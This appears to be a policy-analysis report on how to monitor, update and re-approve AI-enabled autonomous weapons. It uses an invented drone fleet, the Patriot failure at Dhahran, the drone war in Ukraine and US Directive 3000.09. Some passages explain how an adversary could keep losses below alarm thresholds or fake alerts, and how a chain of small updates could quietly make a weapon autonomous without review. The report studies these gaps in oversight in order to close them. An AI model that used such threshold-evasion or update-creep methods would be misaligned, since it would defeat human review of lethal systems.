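The sequential test needs roughly 40 sorties on average, whether the true loss rate is 5% or 15%, compared with about 77 for a single fixed batch with the same two error rates. Deciding earlier saves aircraft, but 40 sorties still take more than three weeks at 12 a week, and a 15% loss rate would mean losing six aircraft in that time.

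The planners can get a faster alarm only by accepting more false ones. If they allow a false alarm 10% of the time, the upper limit falls to 2.20, and losses on the first two sorties are enough to trigger a review. If they allow only 1%, the limit rises to 4.50 and the quickest possible alarm takes five losses. A fleet with a true loss rate of 15% then flies about 60 sorties on average before the test ends. The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The planners can accept more false alarms if a review takes two officers an afternoon than if it keeps twelve aircraft on the ground for a week.

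Wald designed the test for a single decision, but a fleet that flies for years needs many. If planners restart the test for each decision, and each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs is 64%.

Past success can also delay the alarm. An example is the fleet that lost one aircraft in 24 sorties and then, after a new enemy missile radar appeared, eight in the next 36. Assuming the first loss came halfway through the quiet period and the later ones were evenly spaced, the score is −1.46 when the radar appears. The later losses must first cancel out that negative score, so the alarm doesn't sound until the seventh loss after the radar's arrival. If the planners never let the score fall below zero, it sounds at the fourth. This version, called a cumulative sum test, saves three aircraft in this example but raises a false alarm every few hundred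 sorties for as long as the fleet flies.

### Four losses in one ambush

Both kinds of loss count assume that sorties are independent. If four aircraft fly together into an ambush and none returns, the four losses add 4.39 to the score, which is well past the limit. If the losses were independent, the chance of four in a row at the planned rate would be 1 in 160,000.

But the losses were not independent. If the fleet always flies in groups of four, and an ambush destroys the whole group on one group flight in 20, each aircraft still has the planned 5% chance of being lost. The loss of a whole group is therefore no sign that the loss rate has tripled.

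Srivastava's rule is to assume independence only when there is evidence for it. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both will fail 2% of the time if they are independent. If their failures share a cause, both could fail up to 10% of the time.

The simplest fix is to treat each group flight as one trial and the ambush as one loss event, which adds 1.10. This slows the test, because 60 sorties become 15 trials. The same fix applies to images, since 200 frames of one strange vehicle are closer to one unfamiliar input than to 200.

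The ambush may still deserve its own review as a grave event. Four aircraft were lost in one place, and the control policy could be the shared cause, for example if it sent every group along the same valley. Counting the losses as one event should not stop anyone from asking what the four flights had in common.

### What US rules require

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires the armed services to watch for changes to a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, so that they can stay confident it will avoid unintended engagements and resist outside interference. This duty also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to the invented fleet when it is armed. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use. Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, top officials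 must also verify that a monitoring regime can detect changes in the environment, data inputs and use.

Those duties cover several kinds of trigger in the table, including tampering, unfamiliar inputs and use outside the envelope. They cover the loss rate less well. A fleet that loses three times as many aircraft as planned, but never hits the wrong target, might go unnoticed under the monitoring duty unless someone recognised the new radar as a change in the fleet's surroundings. The directive also contains no numerical thresholds, which is understandable in a rule for everything from loitering munitions to ship defences, so each programme has to set its own.

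The rules for buying software give programmes little help with this, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). Lugo and Davis took two imaginary programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. One was an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. At each of five points, such as testing or human oversight, they rated clear guidance on what a programme office should do as explicit, partial or absent.

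Lugo and Davis found the guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, only testing received an explicit rating, and support after fielding was partial. They found clear direction on monitoring a system and controlling its updates, but no standard way to detect drift, which is a decline in performance as conditions move away from the training data. They also found no thresholds for when to retrain a model or seek fresh authorisation. They expect programme offices to be unsure when declining performance requires formal action, and some to treat a significant model change as an ordinary software update.

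The comparison with the flight planner is the best part of the design because it suggests that the gap comes from the AI rather than from loose guidance in general. Only one of the two authors had worked in defence acquisition, and that author did all the coding behind the ratings, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would agree. The study covers planning but not what programmes do later, and its authors caution that it may apply less well to other kinds of autonomous system. They do not list Directive 3000.09 among their main documents. Adding it would strengthen the duty to monitor but would not supply the missing thresholds.

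Lugo and Davis recommend that each AI programme write its triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorisation into its support plan before development starts. Congress may force some revision of the pathway. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, would limit some funds until the Pentagon reports on how it implements the pathway and revises it.

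### A shared record of incidents

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the same Senate draft would create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

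Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, details what such a repository could hold. The military would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour, and failures between operator and machine that weaken control. It would also have to report any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". If the fleet's software marked a bus as a target and the operator refused it, the military would probably have to report the incident. The bill is modelled on aviation safety reporting and would require classified briefings to Congress at least twice a year. A separate provision would protect operators from reprisal for reporting concerns about reliability.

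Pooling records would help most with faults that are too rare for one unit to see a pattern. A fleet of 12 aircraft may mislabel one bus a year, while 20 such fleets with the same perception model would mislabel about 20. Pooling could also help investigators connect separate accidents, such as the US Navy's two drone boat accidents in 2025. But an analyst who searches the records of 20 fleets will keep finding clusters that arose by chance. A repository also wouldn't start a review by itself. The bill would have officials look for trends and share lessons, but it sets no threshold at which anyone must act.

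The repository was not law as of early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its draft on 10 June, but senators withdrew a motion to take it up on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate text was still the committee's. MeriTalk reports that the House committee had proposed a different programme, for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems across the department. That programme would also fix the problems it finds.

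The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The contents list of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a "test and evaluation repository". This repository belongs to the office that manages the Pentagon's test facilities, so its inclusion does not mean that the Senate's incident repository survived the negotiations.

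Any new duty would also need staff. Liang notes that the Senate draft would have the operational test office check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

### From alert to response

Srivastava's framework, published in November 2026, goes further than US rules by attaching a default response to each kind of signal. After serious harm, the operator stops the system until a review is complete. If a safeguard fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, or the system stops if that safeguard was the only barrier. Repeated near misses of the same kind lead to remediation, which means the fault is fixed and independently retested before the system does anything more. A backlog of unread alerts also goes to a higher authority.

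Under these rules, the invented fleet stops armed sorties after a strike on a vehicle that the operator did not select. If a run of buses is labelled as trucks, the perception model goes back to its developers. The operator's consent is the only barrier between a wrong label and a wrong strike, so the rule about safeguards also stops armed sorties if operators miss too many planted errors in practice flights. This applies even if no real sortie has gone wrong.

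No one has tested whether these rules improve decisions, and Srivastava describes the default thresholds as illustrations for each organisation to adjust. The worked example is an invented customer service agent that issues refunds. The advice to stop an agent is harder to apply in combat than the advice to name in advance who must decide. A shop that switches off its refund agent has to process refunds by hand for a while, but a commander who grounds reconnaissance aircraft may leave soldiers without warning of an attack.

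### An enemy who knows the thresholds

An enemy that learns the thresholds can try to stay below them. Under the batch rule, it could indefinitely shoot down two aircraft in every 20 sorties, twice the planned rate, without setting off an alarm. Wald's test has a similar gap. One loss raises the score by about as much as ten safe returns lower it, so an enemy could shoot down one aircraft in every 11 sorties, a loss rate of about 9%, and the score would stay roughly level.

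An enemy could also trigger the alerts on purpose. If three early losses ground the fleet, it could stop reconnaissance for several days with three missiles. Jamming and odd-looking decoys cost even less, and would raise the counts of overrides and unfamiliar images. An enemy might also stage evidence of a strike on civilians.

Keeping the thresholds secret helps only for a time, because the enemy can see when the aircraft stop coming and infer the thresholds from its own successes.

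An enemy that holds back to avoid triggering an alert is the lesser worry. If it could destroy 15% of the aircraft but limits itself to 9%, it gives up about two-fifths of its kills, so the threshold protects the fleet even without an alert. Planners can further lower the losses that go unflagged by testing a loss rate of 5% against 10% instead of 15%, but they would then need many more sorties to reach a decision.

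The risk that an enemy will deliberately trigger alerts is a strong argument against grounding aircraft automatically, but it matters much less for reviews. If officers examine the lost flights while other flights continue, the enemy gains little beyond wasting some of their time. Signals that are easy to fake should therefore start a review, and a person should decide whether to pause flights. A strike on the wrong target, however, may justify halting armed sorties immediately, even if the enemy caused it with a decoy, because the same decoy could work again the next day.

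Random checks have no threshold that an enemy could learn to stay below. Srivastava would reserve part of the monitoring effort for audits chosen at random, regardless of how risky each item appears, but concedes that adversaries who adapt can make earlier evidence worthless. For the fleet, an officer could pick two of each week's 12 sorties at random and review their full records. This would miss most isolated faults, but an enemy trick that affected half the sorties would probably turn up within a week or two.

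## Pausing, restricting or patching: how quickly to act

A review may take days to find out what went wrong, and engineers may then need weeks to build and test a fix. In the meantime, a commander can pause the systems, restrict their use or apply a workaround. The table lists five such holding measures, from mildest to most severe, with rough times for the invented fleet.

| Holding measure | Time to take effect | Cost to the mission | New risk |
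|---|---|---|---|
| Warn operators | Under an hour | Almost none | Operators ignore the warning or guess at its meaning |
| Narrow the operating envelope | A few hours | Some places or targets go unwatched | The enemy moves into the gap or learns the few remaining routes |
| Require human approval for more actions | A few hours, if the software has the setting | Slower reactions and more work for operators | Tired operators approve everything, or jamming cuts them off |
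| Roll back | One or two days | The fleet loses whatever the newer version did better | An old weakness returns |
| Ground the fleet | Under an hour | The whole mission stops | People take over the dangerous work, or no one does it |

Warnings are more useful when they are exact. An operator can do little with "watch for wrong labels" but can act on "the model labels buses as trucks after dusk".

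Narrowing the operating envelope means using the system in only some of the conditions it is approved for. The invented fleet's planners could keep aircraft 25 km from a new enemy radar instead of 15 km. This is a configuration change, so they can make it the same day.

The fleet's operators already select every target, so extra approvals would have to cover other actions, such as any route that passes close to a radar. Directive 3000.09 requires a limited form of this measure. A covered weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Extra approvals need a working data link, so they are a poor choice when the problem is jamming.

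A rollback is a return to an earlier software version whose behaviour is known. If developers retrained the fleet's perception model to detect vehicles under camouflage nets, and the new version began to label buses as trucks, a rollback would stop those errors, but the fleet would again miss vehicles under nets. A rollback would not fix a weakness that both versions share. If the older version also flies close to the new radar, the fleet will keep losing aircraft.

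Grounding is quick to order but hard to sustain. General Atomics could stop flying the YFQ-42A for 44 days because the aircraft was still in testing. In a war, the crews of other aircraft might have to fly the same missions at greater risk. Switching off an air defence system leaves people without protection, so milder measures are more valuable.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The strike wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot interceptor was fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base was switched on, but its software was searching the wrong part of the sky.

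GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains the fault. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The software then examined only that area, called the range gate. If it found an object there, it confirmed the Scud and kept tracking it.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Each tick therefore added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. GAO calculated how far the error moved the range gate.

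| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The software error had mattered little in the conditions engineers designed the Patriot for. They expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the error became deadly because the Army left batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound.

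The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the strike. Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running.

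Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, but they still confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, five days after receiving the data. On 21 February, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was on its way. The message did not define "very long"; officials thought that no one would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail.

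By 25 February, the battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

Simple arithmetic would have made the warning more precise. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour. Project officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, so tracking would fail after about 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to work out this limit.

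Restarting the system reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. The office could have told every battery to restart at least once every eight hours, which would have kept the shift to about 20%. Three restarts a day would have taken each battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes, or 0.3% of the time. Six batteries protected the airfields and ports around Dhahran, so they could have taken turns restarting.

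Installing new software was much more disruptive than restarting, because each change shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. A battery restarted every eight hours would have taken 13 days to lose one hour in total. Regular restarts would have removed the known reason for the failure, although they would not have guaranteed an interception, since a Patriot could track a Scud and still miss. The office could have sent instructions to restart in the message of 21 February, or even earlier.

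### The argument for fast updates

Those who want faster updates can make their case in three premises:

1. The enemy adapts within weeks.
2. Behaviour that used to work then fails.
3. Delay in correcting it costs lives.

If all three are true, updates must be fast. Dhahran supports the claim that delay can lead to deaths, although the cause there was a clock error rather than a clever enemy. The drone war in Ukraine is a better test of the whole argument.

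Much of the adaptation in Ukraine takes months rather than weeks. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, told a Kyiv forum in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. She was urging Ukraine to move faster ("Whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive"), so she had little reason to exaggerate how long changes take.

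Muchitsch (2026) writes in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that nearly half of Russia's jet-powered attack drones escaped interception at the start of the summer of 2026. In early October, Mukhina (2026) still described a similar problem in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*. By early December, the Ukrainian General Staff reported an interception rate of 77.4%. This is Ukraine's own figure, but it suggests that the country needed several months to recover.

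Some changes take years. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and struck Kyiv with drones that use it on 2 December 2026.

New countermeasures can appear in quick succession. Russia's Geran drones use satellite navigation to reach their targets, so Ukraine has to jam that instead of a link to an operator. In September, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Russia was expected to fit the drones that month with 20-element antennas, which can filter out jamming from many directions. A month later, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) described drones that compare the ground with stored pictures and depend less on satellites. Both improvements probably took much longer than a month to develop, but a Ukrainian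 jamming unit would have had to deal with them in one autumn.

These examples mostly involve new hardware. An enemy can change a radio frequency or a jammer's settings much faster, and has little reason to announce it. "Within weeks" may therefore be right for only some countermeasures.

How much testing a force has time for depends heavily on how often the enemy changes its methods. If the enemy changes them every *T* weeks and each correction takes *D* weeks, the system performs badly for *D*/*T* of the time, as long as *D* is smaller than *T*. With a change every 16 weeks and a four-week correction, it performs badly a quarter of the time, and an extra week of testing raises that to 31%. If the enemy changes every four weeks, a four-week correction is out of date as soon as it is ready.

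Old behaviour may also still work some of the time. Muchitsch puts Ukraine's earlier interception rate against jet-powered drones at 50–60%, so the existing defences were still stopping at least half of them. A weapon such as jamming can keep working against some opponents after others have found a way around it. Just Security reports that the drones in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, and that Russia's V2U can operate where radio control is impossible. Yet jamming was still enough of a threat in 2026 for Ukraine's National Guard to switch mostly to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable instead of using radio. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these rose from about a fifth of the drones the Guard used to 70%.

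Even a partial failure can do great harm. At an interception rate of 50–60%, between 40 and 50 of every 100 drones get through, compared with about 23 at 77.4%. Before the improvement, therefore, roughly 17 to 27 more of every 100 drones Russia launched got through Ukraine's defences. This strongly supports the premise that delay leads to deaths.

The argument also holds only if an update can fix the problem, though its supporters may not say so. The National Guard used a cable to counter jamming. Ukraine also developed interceptor drones during 2026, as *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes. Faster software releases would not have replaced the cable or the interceptors. Image-based navigation relies on software, but the drone also needs a camera and stored pictures of its route.

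Collecting data can also slow an update. Kryzhanivska notes that Russia has recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones on daytime attacks, although the drones are more effective at night. Analysts suspect that Russia is using the flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, Russia is accepting worse results now to improve its software later, and faster programming alone would not remove the need to collect the data.

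### Haste and the value of waiting

The main objection to fast updates is that rushing introduces faults. An enemy missile usually destroys one aircraft, while a bad update can put the same fault in all twelve aircraft on the same day. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on what the fleet does while it waits for an update.

In the three weeks after the new enemy radar appeared, it tracked 20 of the invented fleet's flights, and eight of those aircraft did not return, a loss of about 2.7 a week. If an update cut the loss rate on such flights from 40% to 5% and the fleet still brought back all the pictures, it would lose about 0.3 aircraft a week near the radar. Each week of delay would therefore mean losing about 2.3 more aircraft.

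Suppose also that the developers could save a week by skipping some tests, but this would add a 10% chance of a fault that destroys six aircraft. Skipping the tests would therefore lose an average of 0.6 aircraft. If the fleet keeps flying close to the radar while it waits, the rushed update is the better choice.

The answer can change if planners first move the routes 25 km from the radar. At that distance the fleet loses 5% of the aircraft on these flights, the same as after the update, but gets useful pictures only half the time. A week's delay then means losing about 3.3 sets of pictures but no extra aircraft. Rushing the update still means losing 0.6 aircraft on average, so waiting is better if an aircraft is worth more than about 5.6 sets of pictures.

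The best reply to the argument for speed is that it holds only if the system must keep failing until the update arrives. At Dhahran, a restart every eight hours could have kept the system working during the ten days between the release of the corrected software and its delivery.

Holding measures do not always give planners enough time to develop a fix. The enemy can adapt to them, for example by moving the radar 10 km forward. Some failures also have no easy workaround. Ukraine, for example, could not have avoided jet-powered drones by choosing different routes. A restriction can also become permanent because it makes the problem look less urgent. Planners can guard against this by giving each restriction an expiry date, after which a commander has to renew it and explain why the fix is not ready.

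### What US policy asks for

The Pentagon's recent orders strongly favour speed. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, tells military leaders that "speed wins". It asks them to gather users' feedback within days and to aim at "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". It also wants the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, but that deadline does not cover a network that a contractor has trained to fly one type of aircraft.

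The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board could in principle consider waiving its testing rules. The strategy does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver for urgent military need. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, which advises contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the new approach to shorten testing and authorisation.

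The strategy's most contentious instruction is to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what people intend. The strategy neither defines the word nor gives evidence for the comparison, which can hardly hold for every system. A slightly outdated planning tool and a weapon that sometimes attacks the wrong vehicle carry very different risks. The strategy also calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not of the faults that updates introduce. Officials who follow it could therefore miss how often rushed updates cause failures.

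Projects such as Ender's Foundry could help developers act both quickly and carefully. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation and the exchange of lessons between simulations and operations. Better simulators could help developers run more tests in the same time.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, gives more detailed rules. It covers all the department's software, including software embedded in equipment, but exempts research and prototype work until it moves into acquisition or operational use. It directs teams to treat testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates", and to automate them as far as practical so that developers get immediate feedback on every code change. This is a more careful way to move quickly than treating tests as obstacles, provided the automated tests cover the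 conditions in which the system will fight.

Under the instruction, software requirements must also address rollback and recovery. For each AI-enabled capability, officials must set measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for such code. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) interpreted this to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

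These rules would address some of the weaknesses that the Patriot case exposed. The instruction calls for automated monitoring and data from software in use, whereas American Patriot units had no recordings of their own. It also calls for approved software tools to work in disconnected and tactical settings. But it does not require a commander to send out a precise workaround while units wait for a correction.

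Directive 3000.09 requires checks that people can change a weapon quickly when they need to. Testers of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI must confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". If the weapon needs senior review, top officials must also verify before fielding that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors".

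The directive does not set either requirement in hours or days, and being able to reprogram a weapon quickly does not oblige anyone to skip tests. It also does not specify when to start and stop counting. The Patriot office took five days if the count stops when it released the correction, and fifteen if it stops when the correction reached Dhahran. A useful trial for the invented fleet would run from the first alert until the twelfth aircraft has the tested new version, and would separately time how long a precise holding measure takes to reach every operator.

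## When a changed weapon needs new approval

A team that can reprogram a weapon in a few days may still need permission to use the new version. In the United States, the need for permission depends more on the operator's role than on how much of the software has changed. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its strictest requirement is the senior review, in which top officials decide whether the military may develop and field certain autonomous weapons.

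### The senior review, step by step

Officials can work out whether a changed weapon needs senior review by answering five questions in order:

1. Is the system armed? If not, the directive does not apply.
2. Does it have any mode in which it is meant to select and engage targets by itself? If not, it is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt.
3. Will the military use that mode only in one of three exempt ways? If so, the ordinary purchasing rules apply instead.
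4. Have senior officials already approved the weapon? If not, they must review it, even if it is a modified version of a weapon that was not autonomous.
5. If they have, does the new version "substantially differ" from the approved one, so that it falls outside the scope of their approval? If so, they must review it again.

The difference can be in the system's algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments or intended targets, or in the countermeasures expected from the enemy. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls this clause "a particularly consequential addition". Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, which had no such clause. The directive does not define "substantially", but a working group of policy, legal, technical and military officials can advise a service that is unsure.

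Senior officials review a weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. They mainly examine the design and test plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place in the review, and the three officials examine test results, operator training and a completed legal review. A modified version that needs a new review goes through both stages again.

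These stages suit new hardware better than software updates. Formal development starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in the purchasing process, for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. Engineers who retrain a network in three weeks may reach neither point, so it is unclear when they should seek the first approval.

The three exempt uses in the third question are all limited to "materiel" targets, which means equipment and not people:

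- Operator-supervised weapons may defend occupied bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons may defend uncrewed vehicles that are already on operations.
- Autonomous weapons may use force that is neither lethal nor kinetic, such as jamming.

Programme staff must record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before 2023, according to Scharre, the purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review.

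Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region such as the Pacific, need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt classes. They must also use it in ways consistent with its testing and certification. In the invented fleet, a commander could therefore move a patrol area within the tested conditions but could not remove the step where the operator selects the target.

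In cases of urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. However, the waiver clause covers only the senior review. Separate parts of the directive require testing and legal review, so those requirements appear to apply even when a waiver is granted.

### Five changes to the invented fleet

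The invented fleet is exempt from the rule when it carries weapons, because an operator selects every target. To show how the rule treats a weapon that is not exempt, suppose the Pentagon has also approved a version that may find and attack missile launchers by itself in one desert region.

| Change | Senior review for the invented fleet? | Senior review for the launcher-hunting version? |
|---|---|---|
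| Raise the minimum altitude from 2,000 to 3,000 metres | No | No, if the approval covered flights at 3,000 metres |
| Lower the confidence threshold for proposing targets from 90% to 70% | No | Unclear, because the algorithm is the same but makes more mistakes |
| Retrain the perception model to reject decoys | No | Probably, if the decoys are a new kind of countermeasure |
| Add a mission in which the aircraft find and attack missile radars by themselves | Yes, unless the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles applies | Yes, with the same possible exception |
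| Make ten small updates in a row | No, unless together they let the aircraft choose targets | Yes, once the total difference is substantial |

Raising the minimum altitude from 2,000 to 3,000 metres keeps the aircraft further from guns on the ground, but the perception model may make more mistakes because a vehicle directly below covers only about 44% as many pixels. The planners can make this change themselves if testers flew at both heights. Otherwise, 3,000 metres is outside the operating envelope until someone has tested the aircraft there.

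Lowering the confidence threshold is also a configuration change. Suppose the fleet's cameras film 1,000 vehicles in a week, of which 50 are military. At a threshold of 90%, the software flags 40 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones as targets, so 32% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. At 70%, it flags 47 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones, so 67% are civilian. Lowering the threshold therefore finds seven more military vehicles but leaves operators with 76 more mistakes to catch.

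No operator would have to approve each attack by the launcher-hunting version, so if its error rates were similar, many of the extra mistakes could become strikes. Yet the change may not trigger a new review, because a weapon's error rate is not among the five respects that determine whether one is needed. The best argument for a review is that senior officials approved the weapon based on tests at 90%. If they saw results for the whole range from 70% to 95% and approved all of it, a new review would add little.

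Retraining the perception model to reject decoys could require new senior review on two grounds, since it changes both the algorithm and the countermeasures that the weapon is meant to defeat. The clause applies only to modified versions, so a team that retrains the model may need two more rounds of approval, while an unmodified weapon that meets new decoys needs none. The duty to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings should lead to more testing in both cases, but developers still have a reason to postpone the retraining or describe it as minor.

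An exemption from senior review may be broad enough to cover the new mission. The fleet has lost many aircraft to an enemy missile radar, and its commander might want the aircraft to find and attack such radars themselves while an operator watches and can intervene. That would make them autonomous weapons. But the programme's managers could argue that they are exempt because radars are materiel, the operator can stop an attack, and the purpose is to protect uncrewed aircraft on operations.

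Scharre notes that this exemption was new in 2023 and, unlike the one for bases and crewed ships, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. The argument is fairly strong for a radar that is already tracking an aircraft, but weaker for one that the aircraft went out to find, because almost any attack on an enemy's air defences protects someone's aircraft.

Even when the fleet is exempt from senior review, the directive requires tests of any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features still work. It also requires legal review of an intended modification to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

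### Judging a change by its size

When rules are hand-written, a small change in code can mean a small change in behaviour, which is one argument for letting small changes through without new approval. For example, if programmers shorten the fleet's reaction time to a tracking radar from five seconds to three, they can state exactly when the aircraft will behave differently.

A small change to a trained network can greatly change what a weapon does. Suppose an aircraft's network scores two possible routes and picks the one with the higher score. The valley route scores 0.51 and the ridge route 0.49, so the aircraft takes the valley. If retraining raises the ridge score by 0.03, the aircraft takes the ridge and may meet completely different defences. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small change in the weights will move the scores only slightly, but even a slight move can change the route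 when the scores are this close.

Small changes to ordinary code can have large effects too. The Patriot failure at Dhahran, for example, began with rounding one number. Conversely, programmers could translate the fleet's whole autopilot into another programming language, changing every line, without changing how it flies. The amount of changed code determines how much reviewers have to read, but it is weak evidence about what the aircraft will do.

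A second assumption, that small changes add up to a small change, can be wrong. Suppose engineers measure behaviour directly by replaying 1,000 recorded situations after each update, and each update reverses the fleet's yes-or-no decision in 20 of them. After ten updates, as many as 200 decisions could differ from the original version's. If each update affected 20 situations at random, about 168 would differ, because some decisions would flip back.

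In mathematical terms, if *d* is the share of decisions on which two versions differ, then

*d*(first, last) ≤ the sum of *d* over all the updates in between.

This is called the triangle inequality. It sets an upper limit on the total change, but the limit grows with every update.

A review that compares each version only with the one before it can miss this growth. If each update may raise the rate of wrong vehicle labels by up to one percentage point, ten updates could raise it from 4% to 14%. The directive's wording avoids this mistake because it compares the modified weapon with the version that senior officials approved. But it does not require that comparison to be repeated after each update, so a programme has to keep the approved version and its test results and compare each update with them.

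Small updates could also move an exempt weapon into a category that requires senior review. Suppose an operator selects a group of trucks, and the fleet's software may search for them for five minutes if they move. After ten updates that each add five minutes, an aircraft can search for 55 minutes, which is long enough for the original trucks to leave and others to arrive. At some point during those updates, the aircraft started to select targets themselves, and the fleet became an autonomous weapon without a senior review.

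The Pentagon's directive sets no limit on how long or how far a weapon may search for a selected group of targets, so no single update marks the point where a changed weapon needs new approval. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify how tightly operators must define such a group. The Pentagon could do this by setting a maximum search time for each type of target.

### Legal review and weapons that learn

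The international rule on legal review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

The reviewer judges the weapon and its intended uses, not whether each future attack will be lawful. A weapon fails, for example, if it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in any of the settings where the military would use it, or if it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering. A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. The launcher-hunting version might be approved for use in an empty desert but not in a town, where buses and lorries are common.

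Article 36 mentions neither modifications nor software. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in its 2006 guide to legal reviews that a state should also review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function. The US directive is worded more broadly, because it requires legal review of modifications without saying that they must be substantial. This requirement would cover the fleet's decoy update even though the fleet is exempt from senior review. It probably would not cover a new altitude limit within the approved range, because that is a new setting rather than a modified weapon.

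The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives a more detailed test. It is a draft by the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the December 2025 version, states should review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have.

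This test suits software better than the five respects in the US directive, because it is based on how the change affects the weapon's behaviour. Lowering the launcher-hunting version's confidence threshold would probably meet the test, since the weapon would select more targets and make more mistakes. The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it would not apply to the fleet in its usual mode.

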